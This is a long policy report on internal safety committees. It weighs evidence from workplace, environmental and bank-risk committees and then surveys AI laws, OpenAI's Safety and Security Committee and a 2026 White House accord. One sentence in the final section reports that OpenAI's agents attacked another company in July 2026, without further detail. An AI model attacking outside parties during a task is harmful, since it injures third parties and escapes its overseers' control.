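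Injury rates fell no faster at participating companies than at the matched ones. However, Liu and colleagues (2008) found that, among a sample of audited participants, injuries fell more at those that followed the programme's rules than at those that didn't. The 2010 article singled out training. Companies that trained their committee members as required had fewer injuries, but so many companies ignored this or other requirements that the programme had no detectable effect overall. According to Ergoweb, about 5% of participants had no programme at all.

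The finding on training is weaker than the overall comparison because companies chose whether to comply. An employer that trains its committee may also be quicker to replace worn-out machines.

Pennsylvania gave companies the same discount for a token committee as for a good one. The state could have checked more committees, but a small company may not accept much scrutiny for a 5% discount.

### The British figure that did not hold up

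British evidence once looked much stronger. Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995), in *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*, used a 1990 workplace survey to compare injury rates at manufacturing plants that managed safety in different ways. They estimated that plants where managers handled safety alone had 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees, and that plants where unions chose all the employee members of a safety committee had 5.7 fewer.

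British safety agencies cited this result in policy documents as evidence that union involvement could halve injuries. But workplaces whose committees had no union-chosen members had 4.9 fewer injuries than those where management handled safety alone, while workplaces with mixed committees had only 3.4 fewer, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. If union backing made committees effective, the mixed committees should have done better than those with no union-chosen members.

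Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, tried and failed to repeat the analysis. The original model used 42 variables for only 432 plants, and two of its eight safety arrangements covered 13 plants each. Small differences in how the two teams sorted the plants changed the result.

They then grouped together all plants where workers had some role, including those with a representative but no committee, and also tried a similar survey from 1998. The table shows how much the estimates vary.

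| Analysis | Injuries per 1,000, management alone | Injuries per 1,000, with worker involvement | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reilly and colleagues, 1990 survey, all-union committees | 10.6 | 4.9 | Yes |
| Nichols and colleagues, same survey and type of committee | 5.1 | 4.5 | No |
| Nichols and colleagues, 1990, all joint arrangements | 3.4 | 2.9 | Narrowly missed |
| Nichols and colleagues, 1998, all joint arrangements | 16.3 | 15.6 | No |
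| Nichols and colleagues, 1998, adjusted for selection | 36 | 26 | Yes |

The 1998 survey defined injury more broadly, so its rates cannot be compared with those from 1990. Only the gap within each row matters, and it ranges from about 4% to 54%.

The last row is an attempt to correct for selection. At the time of the 1990 survey, only workplaces with unions had a legal right to demand a safety committee, and Litwin's finding suggests that unions were stronger in dangerous workplaces. Nichols and colleagues therefore predicted which plants would have joint arrangements, partly from average pay, and used the prediction in place of the actual arrangement. This works only if pay has no other connection with injuries, which is doubtful because badly paid factory jobs may be more dangerous for other reasons.

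Nichols and colleagues concluded that companies should not leave safety to management alone, and that the surveys support nothing more precise. Even that conclusion seems slightly too strong, since they did not get the result in every test. They also cite Fenn and Ashby's analysis of the 1998 survey, which covered all industries and linked joint arrangements with more reported injuries and illnesses.

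Workers with a committee may report injuries that workers elsewhere keep quiet about, so Fenn and Ashby's result need not mean that the committees did harm. Judging an AI company's committee by the company's incident reports would raise the same difficulty, because a committee that encouraged staff to report problems would make the company look more dangerous.

### Promises to self-police

Companies also promise regulators that they will look for their own violations, with or without a committee. Braithwaite's proposal for enforced self-regulation depends on whether companies keep such promises when officials are watching.

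Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Sites that promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to follow through if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

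This partly supports the theory that a strong regulator makes self-policing stricter. Close inspection helped, as DeMarzo and colleagues' model would suggest, but direct threats seemed to produce emptier promises. Perhaps a company that promises under threat mainly wants the threat to go away. However, regulators also tend to threaten companies they already suspect, so the threats may not have caused the emptier promises.

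The companies that most needed to police themselves were the least likely to do it, which is more troubling for anyone who wants to rely on internal committees. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

The American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care, a self-policing programme, in 1989 to repair the industry's public image. Members promised to follow common codes of conduct on matters such as pollution, but for more than a decade the programme required no outside certification and did not penalise companies that fell short.

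King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared toxic releases from members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, between 1987 and 1996. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. They concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists three reasons why self-regulation schemes go wrong. Dirty companies may join to benefit from the reputation of clean ones. Members may make less effort once they have joined, since outsiders can't see what they do. And a company that stays out still benefits if the whole industry's image improves.

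The selection problem also makes the slow progress of Responsible Care members harder to interpret. If companies with stubborn pollution problems were more likely to join, they might have improved slowly with or without the programme. The programme may also have pushed non-members to clean up, which would make members look worse by comparison. It is safer to conclude that membership did not prove a company was improving than that membership made it dirtier.

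Responsible Care was an industry programme, so it is more relevant to the Frontier Model Forum than to a committee inside OpenAI. The two studies are also not a controlled comparison of strong and weak regulators, because they cover different companies and outcomes, and the chemical companies still had to obey environmental law.

### Bank risk committees after Dodd-Frank

American banks provide the best test of required board committees. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, required publicly traded bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with more than $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer.

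Researchers can use the $10 billion line because a bank with $9.9 billion in assets is much like one with $10.1 billion, but only the larger one must have the committee. If risk committees made banks safer, risk should drop just above the line. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) looked for such a drop. It also compared how risk changed at banks that the law forced to act with how it changed at other banks over the same period.

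Neither the committee nor the risk officer reduced risk near these thresholds, although Balasubramanyan and colleagues found strong evidence that bank risk fell after the Act passed. A simple before-and-after study would have shown safer banks with new committees, and might well have led researchers to credit the committees. The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), also reports no evidence that either the committee or the officer affected risk. According to a summary by Drexel University, where one of the researchers works, banks started paying more attention to risk, but the increase was unconnected to either requirement.

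A comparison of banks with around $10 billion in assets is weak evidence about the very largest banks, which most resemble the leading AI developers in the harm they could do. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not apply the same test to the risk officer because there were too few banks near $50 billion, even when they included all those with between $20 billion and $80 billion in assets.

Smaller banks also set up committees that the Act did not require. If a bank just below the $10 billion threshold already has a committee, comparing it with a bank just above the threshold shows little about what committees do.

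### Banks that chose a committee and banks that had to

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) uses data on American banks from 2003 to 2018. It treats banks that set up a risk committee before 2010 as having done so voluntarily, and those that set one up later as having done so because of the Act.

The banks in the second group did not become less risky after setting up a committee. The volunteers' shares lost less on the worst 5% of trading days but were more volatile overall. Expertise had a clearer benefit. Volunteer banks whose committees had more members with experience or training in risk had fewer bad loans and earned better returns for the risk they took.

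The estimated effect of expertise was large. Raising the share of risk experts on a committee from zero to half was associated with a fall in bad loans equal to 0.25% of the bank's assets. In 2006, bad loans averaged 0.5% of assets at banks with a risk committee.

A bank that recruits experts to a committee it doesn't legally need probably takes risk seriously in other ways, so this result doesn't prove that committees work only when they are voluntary. Stulz and colleagues compared each bank with itself over time, which removes differences between banks that never change. But a bank might have hired a more cautious chief executive and set up the committee in the same year, and this method can't separate the two effects.

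In 2006, 24 of the 61 large banks in the data had voluntarily set up a risk committee. During the crisis in 2007 and 2008, these banks did not have lower risk or fewer bad loans than the others, and their return on assets was lower. The comparison used only 77 observations, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

Stulz and colleagues suggest that the mandate failed because some banks had little use for a risk committee, even one set up in earnest. A bank that mostly lends to local businesses can track its risks through its ordinary accounts, which its audit committee already checks, so a required risk committee has little to do. In 2006 the banks with risk committees tended to be larger and more complex, and to have less capital to absorb losses. A frontier AI developer resembles these banks more than the local lender, because its accounts don't show whether a model could help someone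 make a weapon.

They also point out that a good committee might not reduce risk. A board that trusts its risk figures may decide it can safely take more risk. Similarly, a thorough review at an AI company might give managers the confidence to release a model they would otherwise have held back. That might be the right decision for the company, but a public regulator has to consider people who never agreed to the risk.

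### Half the meeting goes to the regulator

In 2017 one of the researchers interviewed the chairs of 19 risk committees, 14 of them at banks, for an average of more than two hours each. The chairs said their committees spent about 54% of meeting time on regulatory matters, much of it preparing for the next inspection or dealing with problems from the last one.

This supports the idea that a regulator can weaken a committee without taking away its powers, by filling its agenda. How much other work suffered is less clear. The researchers used two AI language models to assess, from transcripts of the bank interviews, whether each committee still had enough time for new problems. Among the interviews with clear evidence, the answer was yes for 38% with one model and 75% with the other. Stulz and colleagues treat the question as open, and add that the burden was heaviest at banks that had to run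 stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a severe recession.

On the four tests, the committees also had good access to information and some independence from the chief executive they were supposed to check, which many AI committees would want. All 18 chairs who answered a question about their main contact named the chief risk officer rather than the chief executive. Most met that officer without the chief executive present, and many met the regulators that way too.

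Stulz and colleagues conclude that the committees did not just approve whatever managers proposed. Their interviews with committee chairs give this some support, but the chairs were describing their own work, and only 19 of the 203 companies on the original list took part. Asked how often their committee disagreed with managers about risk policy, the chairs gave an average answer of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. That low average could mean that committees settle disagreements early or that they never raise them.

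Some chairs also seemed to see pleasing the regulator as a large part of the job. One said of his regulator, "I don't ever surprise him or ever embarrass him." This attitude probably gets bad news to officials sooner, but it might also make a chair reluctant to raise a danger that the regulator had missed.

### Willing companies and watchful inspectors

Committees and promises did better in companies that seemed to want them. In Pennsylvania, these companies trained their committee members; under the Clean Air Act, they made promises without being threatened; and in banking, they recruited experts early. Selection could explain part of all three results, so they don't show that a regulator should leave reluctant companies alone, especially since those companies may be the most likely to cause harm.

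The studies disagree more about whether close supervision helps. Short and Toffel found that companies kept their promises when inspectors watched them, yet banks were among the most closely supervised businesses in America and their compulsory committees had no measurable effect on risk. The findings may differ because the studies measured different outcomes. Nobody at a chemical plant wants an illegal leak for its own sake, whereas banks make money by taking risks, and their shareholders may want more risk than the public does. AI companies have a similar reason to take risks, since they can lose customers by delaying a release.

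What inspectors look at may matter as well. An inspector at an industrial site can check the pollution controls directly. Bank supervisors can check risk directly too, but they also read the risk committee's minutes, which the committee can write with supervisors in mind.

### Would the committees outlast the law?

Almost all of this research measures how committees affect injuries, pollution or bank risk, not whether they survive a change in the law. The bank data come closest to measuring survival, but they mostly show committees becoming more common.

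In 2003, only 20% of the large banks in Stulz and colleagues' data had a risk committee. The share was above 45% from 2007, before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and above 90% from 2014. Among banks with less than $10 billion in assets, which the Act did not require to have a committee, the share rose from about 3% in 2003 to 54% in 2018. The number of these small banks fell sharply over the same period, so part of the rise may be because banks without committees were more likely to disappear. Some small banks may also have formed committees because they expected to grow past $10 billion or thought regulators would approve.

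None of the chairs interviewed in 2017 said their board would move risk oversight back to the audit committee if the law stopped requiring a separate risk committee, even where the law had been the reason for creating one. They were speaking hypothetically about committees they led, so their answers are weak evidence. In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold for a compulsory risk committee from $10 billion to $50 billion, which allowed banks between the two thresholds to close theirs. Counting how many did so would directly test whether committees created by law can survive once the requirement is lifted, but Stulz and colleagues' data end in 2018.

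## What AI laws and agreements say about internal committees

Most laws written for frontier AI don't require an internal safety committee. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills and a model law proposed by Anthropic, and found that all of them require a developer to adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks of its models and reduce those risks. Legislators have mostly let the company decide who does this work and who has veto power.

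The exceptions are China's ethics rules, which require a committee and give it a veto, and the EU's Code of Practice, which strongly encourages one. There is also an agreement that protects OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and another that commits six companies to have a board committee but has no legal force.

### Three American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers internal governance in one line. The act requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics, and the ninth is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". "These processes" are the others in the framework, such as setting risk thresholds and responding to incidents. A company could satisfy this clause by describing a board committee with a veto, a staff group like OpenAI's SAG, or one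 vice-president.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer in effect decides how much legal protection its internal committee has, because it writes its own framework and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. If the framework requires a committee to approve every release, and managers release a model without that approval, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation was. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework.

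In California, a company that writes "the committee must approve" in its published framework takes on a duty that it could avoid by writing "the committee advises", so cautious lawyers have a reason to promise little. The company can also change the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Tarn, the invented company whose lawyers changed "approve" to "advise", could legally do the same in California, but it would have to explain the change publicly if the committee's veto was in its published framework. This is a modest gain for the committee, because companies can usually rewrite an internal charter without telling anyone.

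SB 53 does more to get information to directors. A large developer must let employees who work on risk report dangers anonymously within the company, and must update anyone who files a report every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in a report. This gives directors a source of information other than managers' presentations. The law gives staff committees no right to see the reports.

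The $1 million penalty doesn't seem to apply to a company that fails to run this channel. The clause Kodama and Chen quote covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the framework. The channel comes under California's labour code, so an employee would probably have to go to court to enforce it.

New York's RAISE Act became much milder before it was final. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes with legislators. The amended law omits that ban and follows California's model, including the duty to describe internal governance. According to CSIS, the final text also dropped mandatory outside evaluation after fierce opposition.

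Kodama and Chen report that New York expects companies' frameworks to be more detailed than California does. A company may therefore have to explain more about who reviews a model, but it doesn't have to give the reviewers any power. CSIS lists New York's RAISE Act as one of two frameworks in its comparison without whistleblower protections, so New York has no equivalent of California's internal channel.

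Illinois's SB 315 also appears to leave internal arrangements to the company. But it requires outside audits, which could help a committee, because an auditor who checks a company against its own framework would have to ask for evidence that any committee named in it had done its job. In California and New York, a company only has to disclose whether it uses outside assessors.

None of the three laws gives an internal committee the power to stop a release. A committee has that power only if its company grants it, and the law then helps enforce the company's promise. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and CSIS found no shutdown requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

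### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice describes who should oversee safety in more detail than the state laws do. Its eighth commitment on safety and security requires companies that sign the Code to assign responsibility for systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The responsibilities are overseeing how the company manages these risks, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is good enough. Each company must divide them among its board or another suitable independent body, its executives, its operational teams, and internal and external auditors.

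The Code also describes an arrangement that counts as meeting this requirement. Oversight goes to a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to one or more independent bodies, such as a council. A smaller company can give the job to one director. An executive who does not run research or product development supports and monitors risk management, and someone else, such as the head of internal audit, checks whether it is adequate.

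A large developer can therefore sign the Code without having a committee, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that its own arrangement is adequate. Most companies would probably prefer to set up a committee or add AI to the duties of an existing one, so the Code could still lead to many committees.

The Code also covers staff and independence, which the state laws mostly omit. Kodama and Chen's summary includes duties to give risk teams adequate resources, keep risk staff independent, reward them for estimating risk correctly and let people challenge decisions. The resources include people, money, computing power and access to information. Tarn moved its committee's only two analysts to a compliance department, which would be hard to reconcile with these duties.

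But the Code does not give the committee a veto. Under another commitment, signatories may go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Each company decides who makes that judgement, so a board committee could oversee the company's procedures without voting on any release.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must still meet the duties in the AI Act that it is meant to satisfy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta has refused to sign the Code, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act. According to guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, companies in this position may face more requests for information, because the AI Office will understand less about how they work.

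The AI Office can at least check what a company's safety framework says about its committee, because signatories have to send it their frameworks. It can also demand documents, which could presumably include the committee's minutes. No American state currently supervises internal committees this closely, though bank supervisors' experience with risk committees suggests that members may start writing the minutes with the regulator in mind.

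### Ethics committees in China and South Korea

China has the strongest committee requirement of the countries covered here, although it concerns research ethics more than catastrophic accidents. In 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued trial measures on ethics review, which took effect that December. Companies, universities and other institutions working in fields such as AI, medicine and the life sciences must have an ethics committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas.

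A committee needs at least seven members, including experts in the technology, ethics and law, and people from outside the organisation. Researchers can't begin a project covered by the measures until the committee approves it by a two-thirds vote of the members present. The committee must also monitor approved projects and can suspend or end them. These powers are closer to those of an American research ethics board than to those of most AI companies' committees.

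Some AI projects also need a second review by outside experts. These include systems that can sway public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at stake. The organisation's own committee reviews the project first, then a local or industry authority arranges the expert review. Officials can waive the second review if a regulator already checks ethics as part of its own approval. The regulator then replaces the outside experts, but the internal committee still reviews the project, as happened with gene therapy in the United States.

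The veto may be weaker than it looks, because the organisation appoints the members who can refuse its projects, and "ethically sensitive" is vague enough for a company to argue that its work doesn't qualify. The measures also leave penalties largely to other laws. Each organisation with a committee must register it on a national platform and file an annual report, so officials can at least see which organisations claim to have one.

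An organisation without a suitable committee can ask another organisation's committee to review its work. In August 2025 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published separate draft ethics measures for AI, under which local service centres could also review other organisations' work. Small companies may need such help. But the history of American research ethics boards shows that even organisations with their own committees may send reviews elsewhere once they have a faster option.

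Article 28 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, allows but does not require companies, universities and research institutes to set up a "private autonomous AI ethics committee". The committee can check whether the organisation follows ethical principles, look into safety and human rights, and train staff.

The Act regulates who sits on this committee more closely than what the committee can do. Members can't all be of the same sex, and they must include an outsider and someone qualified to judge social and ethical questions. The organisation decides almost everything else. The law doesn't require a company to have a committee or to follow its advice. The clause may encourage a company that already wants a committee to include an outsider, but it would also suit a company that wants a committee for show.

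### The terms that protect OpenAI's committee

The most detailed legal protection for any AI company's safety committee comes from charity law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit based in California, so the attorneys general of both states supervise it. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a non-profit is meant to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

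In October 2024, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's plan to free its business from its non-profit's control. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI proposed to put the business in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, that the non-profit would still control. A year after the review began, both officials agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments from OpenAI. The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) lists these in 28 numbered paragraphs.

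The SSC belongs to the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The memorandum requires the Foundation and the company to sign an agreement giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions in developing and deploying models. OpenAI must send California's attorney general this agreement and any important amendment to it.

The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds, so managers can't answer an objection just by pointing to test results within the limits.

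Another clause requires the company's certificate of incorporation to make directors consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. The same rule covers the members of the SSC. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose. Under this rule, an OpenAI director can't properly vote for a release on the grounds that a delay would cost the company billions of dollars.

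The rule limits directors' reasons more than their decisions. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely believe that a quick release serves this mission, perhaps because a less careful competitor would otherwise get ahead. A director who mainly wanted the revenue could give the same reason, and a court would struggle to tell the two apart.

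The terms give the SSC's chair good access to what the company's board knows. He isn't a director of the company, but he can attend all meetings of its board and committees. He also receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about AI safety and security. But if managers keep a test result from the company's board, the memorandum gives the chair no separate right to it.

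The Foundation can also call on the company's employees, models and research free of charge when it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the Foundation and the company disagree about how much help is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This could help a committee that lacks its own analysts, although borrowed employees still depend on the company for their careers. The memorandum does not guarantee the SSC staff or a budget.

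Its provisions on independence are weaker. Within a year of the restructuring, the Foundation had to have at least one director, besides the SSC's chair, who did not also serve on the company's board. Most of its directors could still serve on both boards, though those who do must take annual training on their duties to each. Someone who helped approve the company's commercial plans could therefore still sit on the committee that reviews the safety of those plans.

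OpenAI must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. It must give at least 21 days' notice of some other changes, such as a change in the company's mission or in who controls it, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review them. The memorandum sets no minimum notice period for changes to the SSC and gives the attorney general no express right to block them, but he keeps all his existing legal rights. Either side can take a dispute to a San Francisco court, and neither can end the agreement alone. Delaware also receives advance notice of significant governance changes.

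OpenAI doesn't have to tell either official how the SSC uses its powers, even when the committee halts a release or meets resistance from managers. The SSC has no regular meeting with California's attorney general, although members of another Foundation committee, on mission and strategy, must be available to meet him twice a year, and the company's senior staff must be available every quarter.

These terms probably gave the SSC no new power over releases, assuming the memorandum is accurate about earlier practice. It refers to authority that the non-profit's board had granted in September 2024, and describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice". But the terms did make that authority harder for OpenAI to take away. In 2024 the committee's powers rested on a board resolution, which the board could have reversed quietly. Now they also rest on a contract and on commitments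 to two attorneys general.

Other AI companies' committees are unlikely to get the same protection. The attorneys general could supervise OpenAI because a charity controlled it, and OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring. Anthropic, Google and Meta are not charities, so officials would need another source of leverage. Even for OpenAI, the terms show only what the company agreed to, not whether it has complied.

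### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies to more companies, but its provisions on committees are much less detailed. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord describes four layers of controls and audits.

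The first layer is a set of controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An internal team checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls, the internal team, and the external auditor or evaluator, and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

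Under this arrangement, the directors' committee hears from an internal team, an outside auditor and the people running the controls. It can compare their accounts, so managers would find it harder to hide a problem. Having directors oversee AI safety is also a new commitment for Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code.

The committee's powers are unclear. As National Law Review points out, the Accord does not specify what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. The committee might need to delay a dangerous model's release to make sure the company fixes it, but the Accord does not expressly give the committee that power. The Accord also sets no standards for auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, and companies don't have to publish audit results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor.

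The Accord has no regulator and no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", but the administration announced no way to enforce it, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

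The Accord raises the possibility of turning its measures into law, and Mark Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start". But the Accord could also make a law seem less necessary, as theories of pre-emptive self-regulation would predict. Duball described it as a stopgap while Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked.

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC lead it. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. One of the report's three subjects is model control and accountability.

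According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the Accord gives the task force no penalty to impose. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might act against a company that falsely advertised its compliance. That power would not help much against a company that admitted it had no committee.

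CNA reported that members of the task force met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same day, the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord.

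The promise about the committee is the weakest of these. The companies agreed to hire an auditor, but they agreed only to try to hold a committee meeting, and one meeting would be enough to keep that promise. Facebook's privacy committee has to meet every quarter. The Accord committee would also review compliance with the Accord, which is different from reviewing a model before its release.

The order of the deadlines may also cause problems, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before the target date for the committee's meeting. Unless an existing committee makes the choice, managers will probably pick the auditor who is supposed to check their work, as they often did in financial auditing before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The auditor may also start before the company has agreed minimum standards for the controls under audit.

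If the 120 days run from 15 October, they end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the committees are due to meet. The task force could learn whether the committees met, but it would have little time to see whether the meetings changed anything.

A company can also choose which directors to designate. OpenAI could designate its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), or perhaps the independent audit and risk committee that its 2025 terms require at the company itself. The SSC has the right to approve safety decisions, but the memorandum gives the audit and risk committee no such right. Anthropic could not simply designate its Long-Term Benefit Trust, because the trustees are not a committee of the board.

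California's SB 53 could make some of these voluntary promises enforceable. If a large developer includes its Accord committee in its published framework, it must follow that framework or risk a fine. The law also requires the framework to describe how the company uses industry best practices, which may eventually include the standards the signatories have agreed to develop. The company could still avoid most of the risk of a fine by describing the committee vaguely.

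### Formal standing and actual influence

AI laws and agreements can show whether a company must have a safety committee, whether managers may overrule it and who can enforce its rights. They show much less about how the committee works in practice. For example, a committee with a right to information may still receive it too late to use. OpenAI's SAG has no veto and no protection in the 2025 terms, but it might influence more decisions than a board committee with better legal rights, because its members assess models directly.

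Officials would learn more about how internal committees work in practice if companies had to report when managers overruled one, as Braithwaite proposed in 1982. None of the American or European texts requires this. California protects employees who choose to report a serious danger, but the law may not cover a committee member whose only concern is that a launch is premature.

| Text | Binding? | Committee required? | Power to stop a project or release | Who checks |
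|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | No, the company describes its governance | Only if the company grants it | Attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | No, the company describes its governance | Only if the company grants it | DIGIT and the attorney general |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, from January 2027 | Apparently not | Only if the company grants it | Attorney general, with outside audits from 2028 |
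| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a way to meet binding duties | Not strictly, but it is the standard route for large companies | None specified for the committee | AI Office |
| China, 2023 ethics measures | Yes | Yes, for ethically sensitive research | Yes | Ministries and local authorities |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Yes, but the committee clause is optional | No | None | No specific body |
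| OpenAI restructuring terms | Yes | Yes, the SSC | Yes | Attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| White House Accord | No | Signatories have promised one | None specified | Nobody with power to enforce it |

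## How AI companies' committees have fared since regulation began

OpenAI's two committees have left a fuller public record than those of its competitors, and the most useful part came from court proceedings. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the board committee that can halt a release, has formally asked for a delay twice. But nobody outside the company knows whether it heard about the events that led OpenAI's agents to attack another company in July 2026. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the staff group that advises managers, has a smaller role in the framework that California can enforce than in OpenAI's voluntary one.

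### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025, shortly after OpenAI's restructuring, a reporter asked the SSC's chair, Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, whether the committee had ever had to halt a release. Kolter declined to say because the committee's proceedings were confidential, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. He said that the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

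In May 2026, Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, one of the company's founders, had sued over its conversion into a more ordinary business. Kolter said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had resisted.

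Kolter's testimony appears in a September report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. The campaign considers OpenAI's restructuring a major loss for the public, so it is not neutral, but it called his testimony encouraging.

Kolter's testimony is the best evidence so far that a committee at an AI company can affect a release in practice. The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones. A committee can hold up a launch without voting no by refusing to finish its review until it has the data, so a count of vetoes would understate its influence.

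The quoted testimony doesn't identify the models, the reasons for the delays or their length. Managers may have accepted the delays because they respect the committee, or because it asked only for delays that caused them little trouble. The dates of the requests matter most for judging the effect of regulation. If both came before California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, they show that the committee had influence without an AI regulator.

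It is also unclear which decisions OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may veto. Its approval right covers actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines them. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), another unpublished document, from September 2024, apparently sets out the earlier scope of the SSC's powers. The campaign wants to know, for instance, whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

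### Part-time directors with no visible staff

The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. Its known hires work on grants and general operations, and in September it still had no chief executive.

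OpenAI could be lending analysts to the committee without announcing it. The restructuring terms require the company to provide staff that the Foundation reasonably needs, but the agreement on this is not public either. Bret Taylor, who chairs both the Foundation's board and the company's, gave some reason to doubt that OpenAI is doing so when he, at the same trial, called the company "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and the non-profit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about staff for safety research, not the SSC, but his description still leaves out the non-profit's power to stop the company's releases.

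The support available to the SAG is in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as disbanding a team, since a company can move the members to other departments and say their work continues. If the newspaper is right, the SAG has probably lost some of the people whose test results it relied on.

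The committee's independence has improved a little. The restructuring terms gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second Foundation director who, like Kolter, did not also serve on the company's board. By early September it had not named one. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

Then, in September, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC, according to Сизов (2026), *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. Christiano helped develop a standard method of training language models from human feedback at OpenAI. He left in 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether models could threaten the people who make them. The article does not mention whether he also joined the company's board, so it is unclear whether his appointment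 satisfies the requirement.

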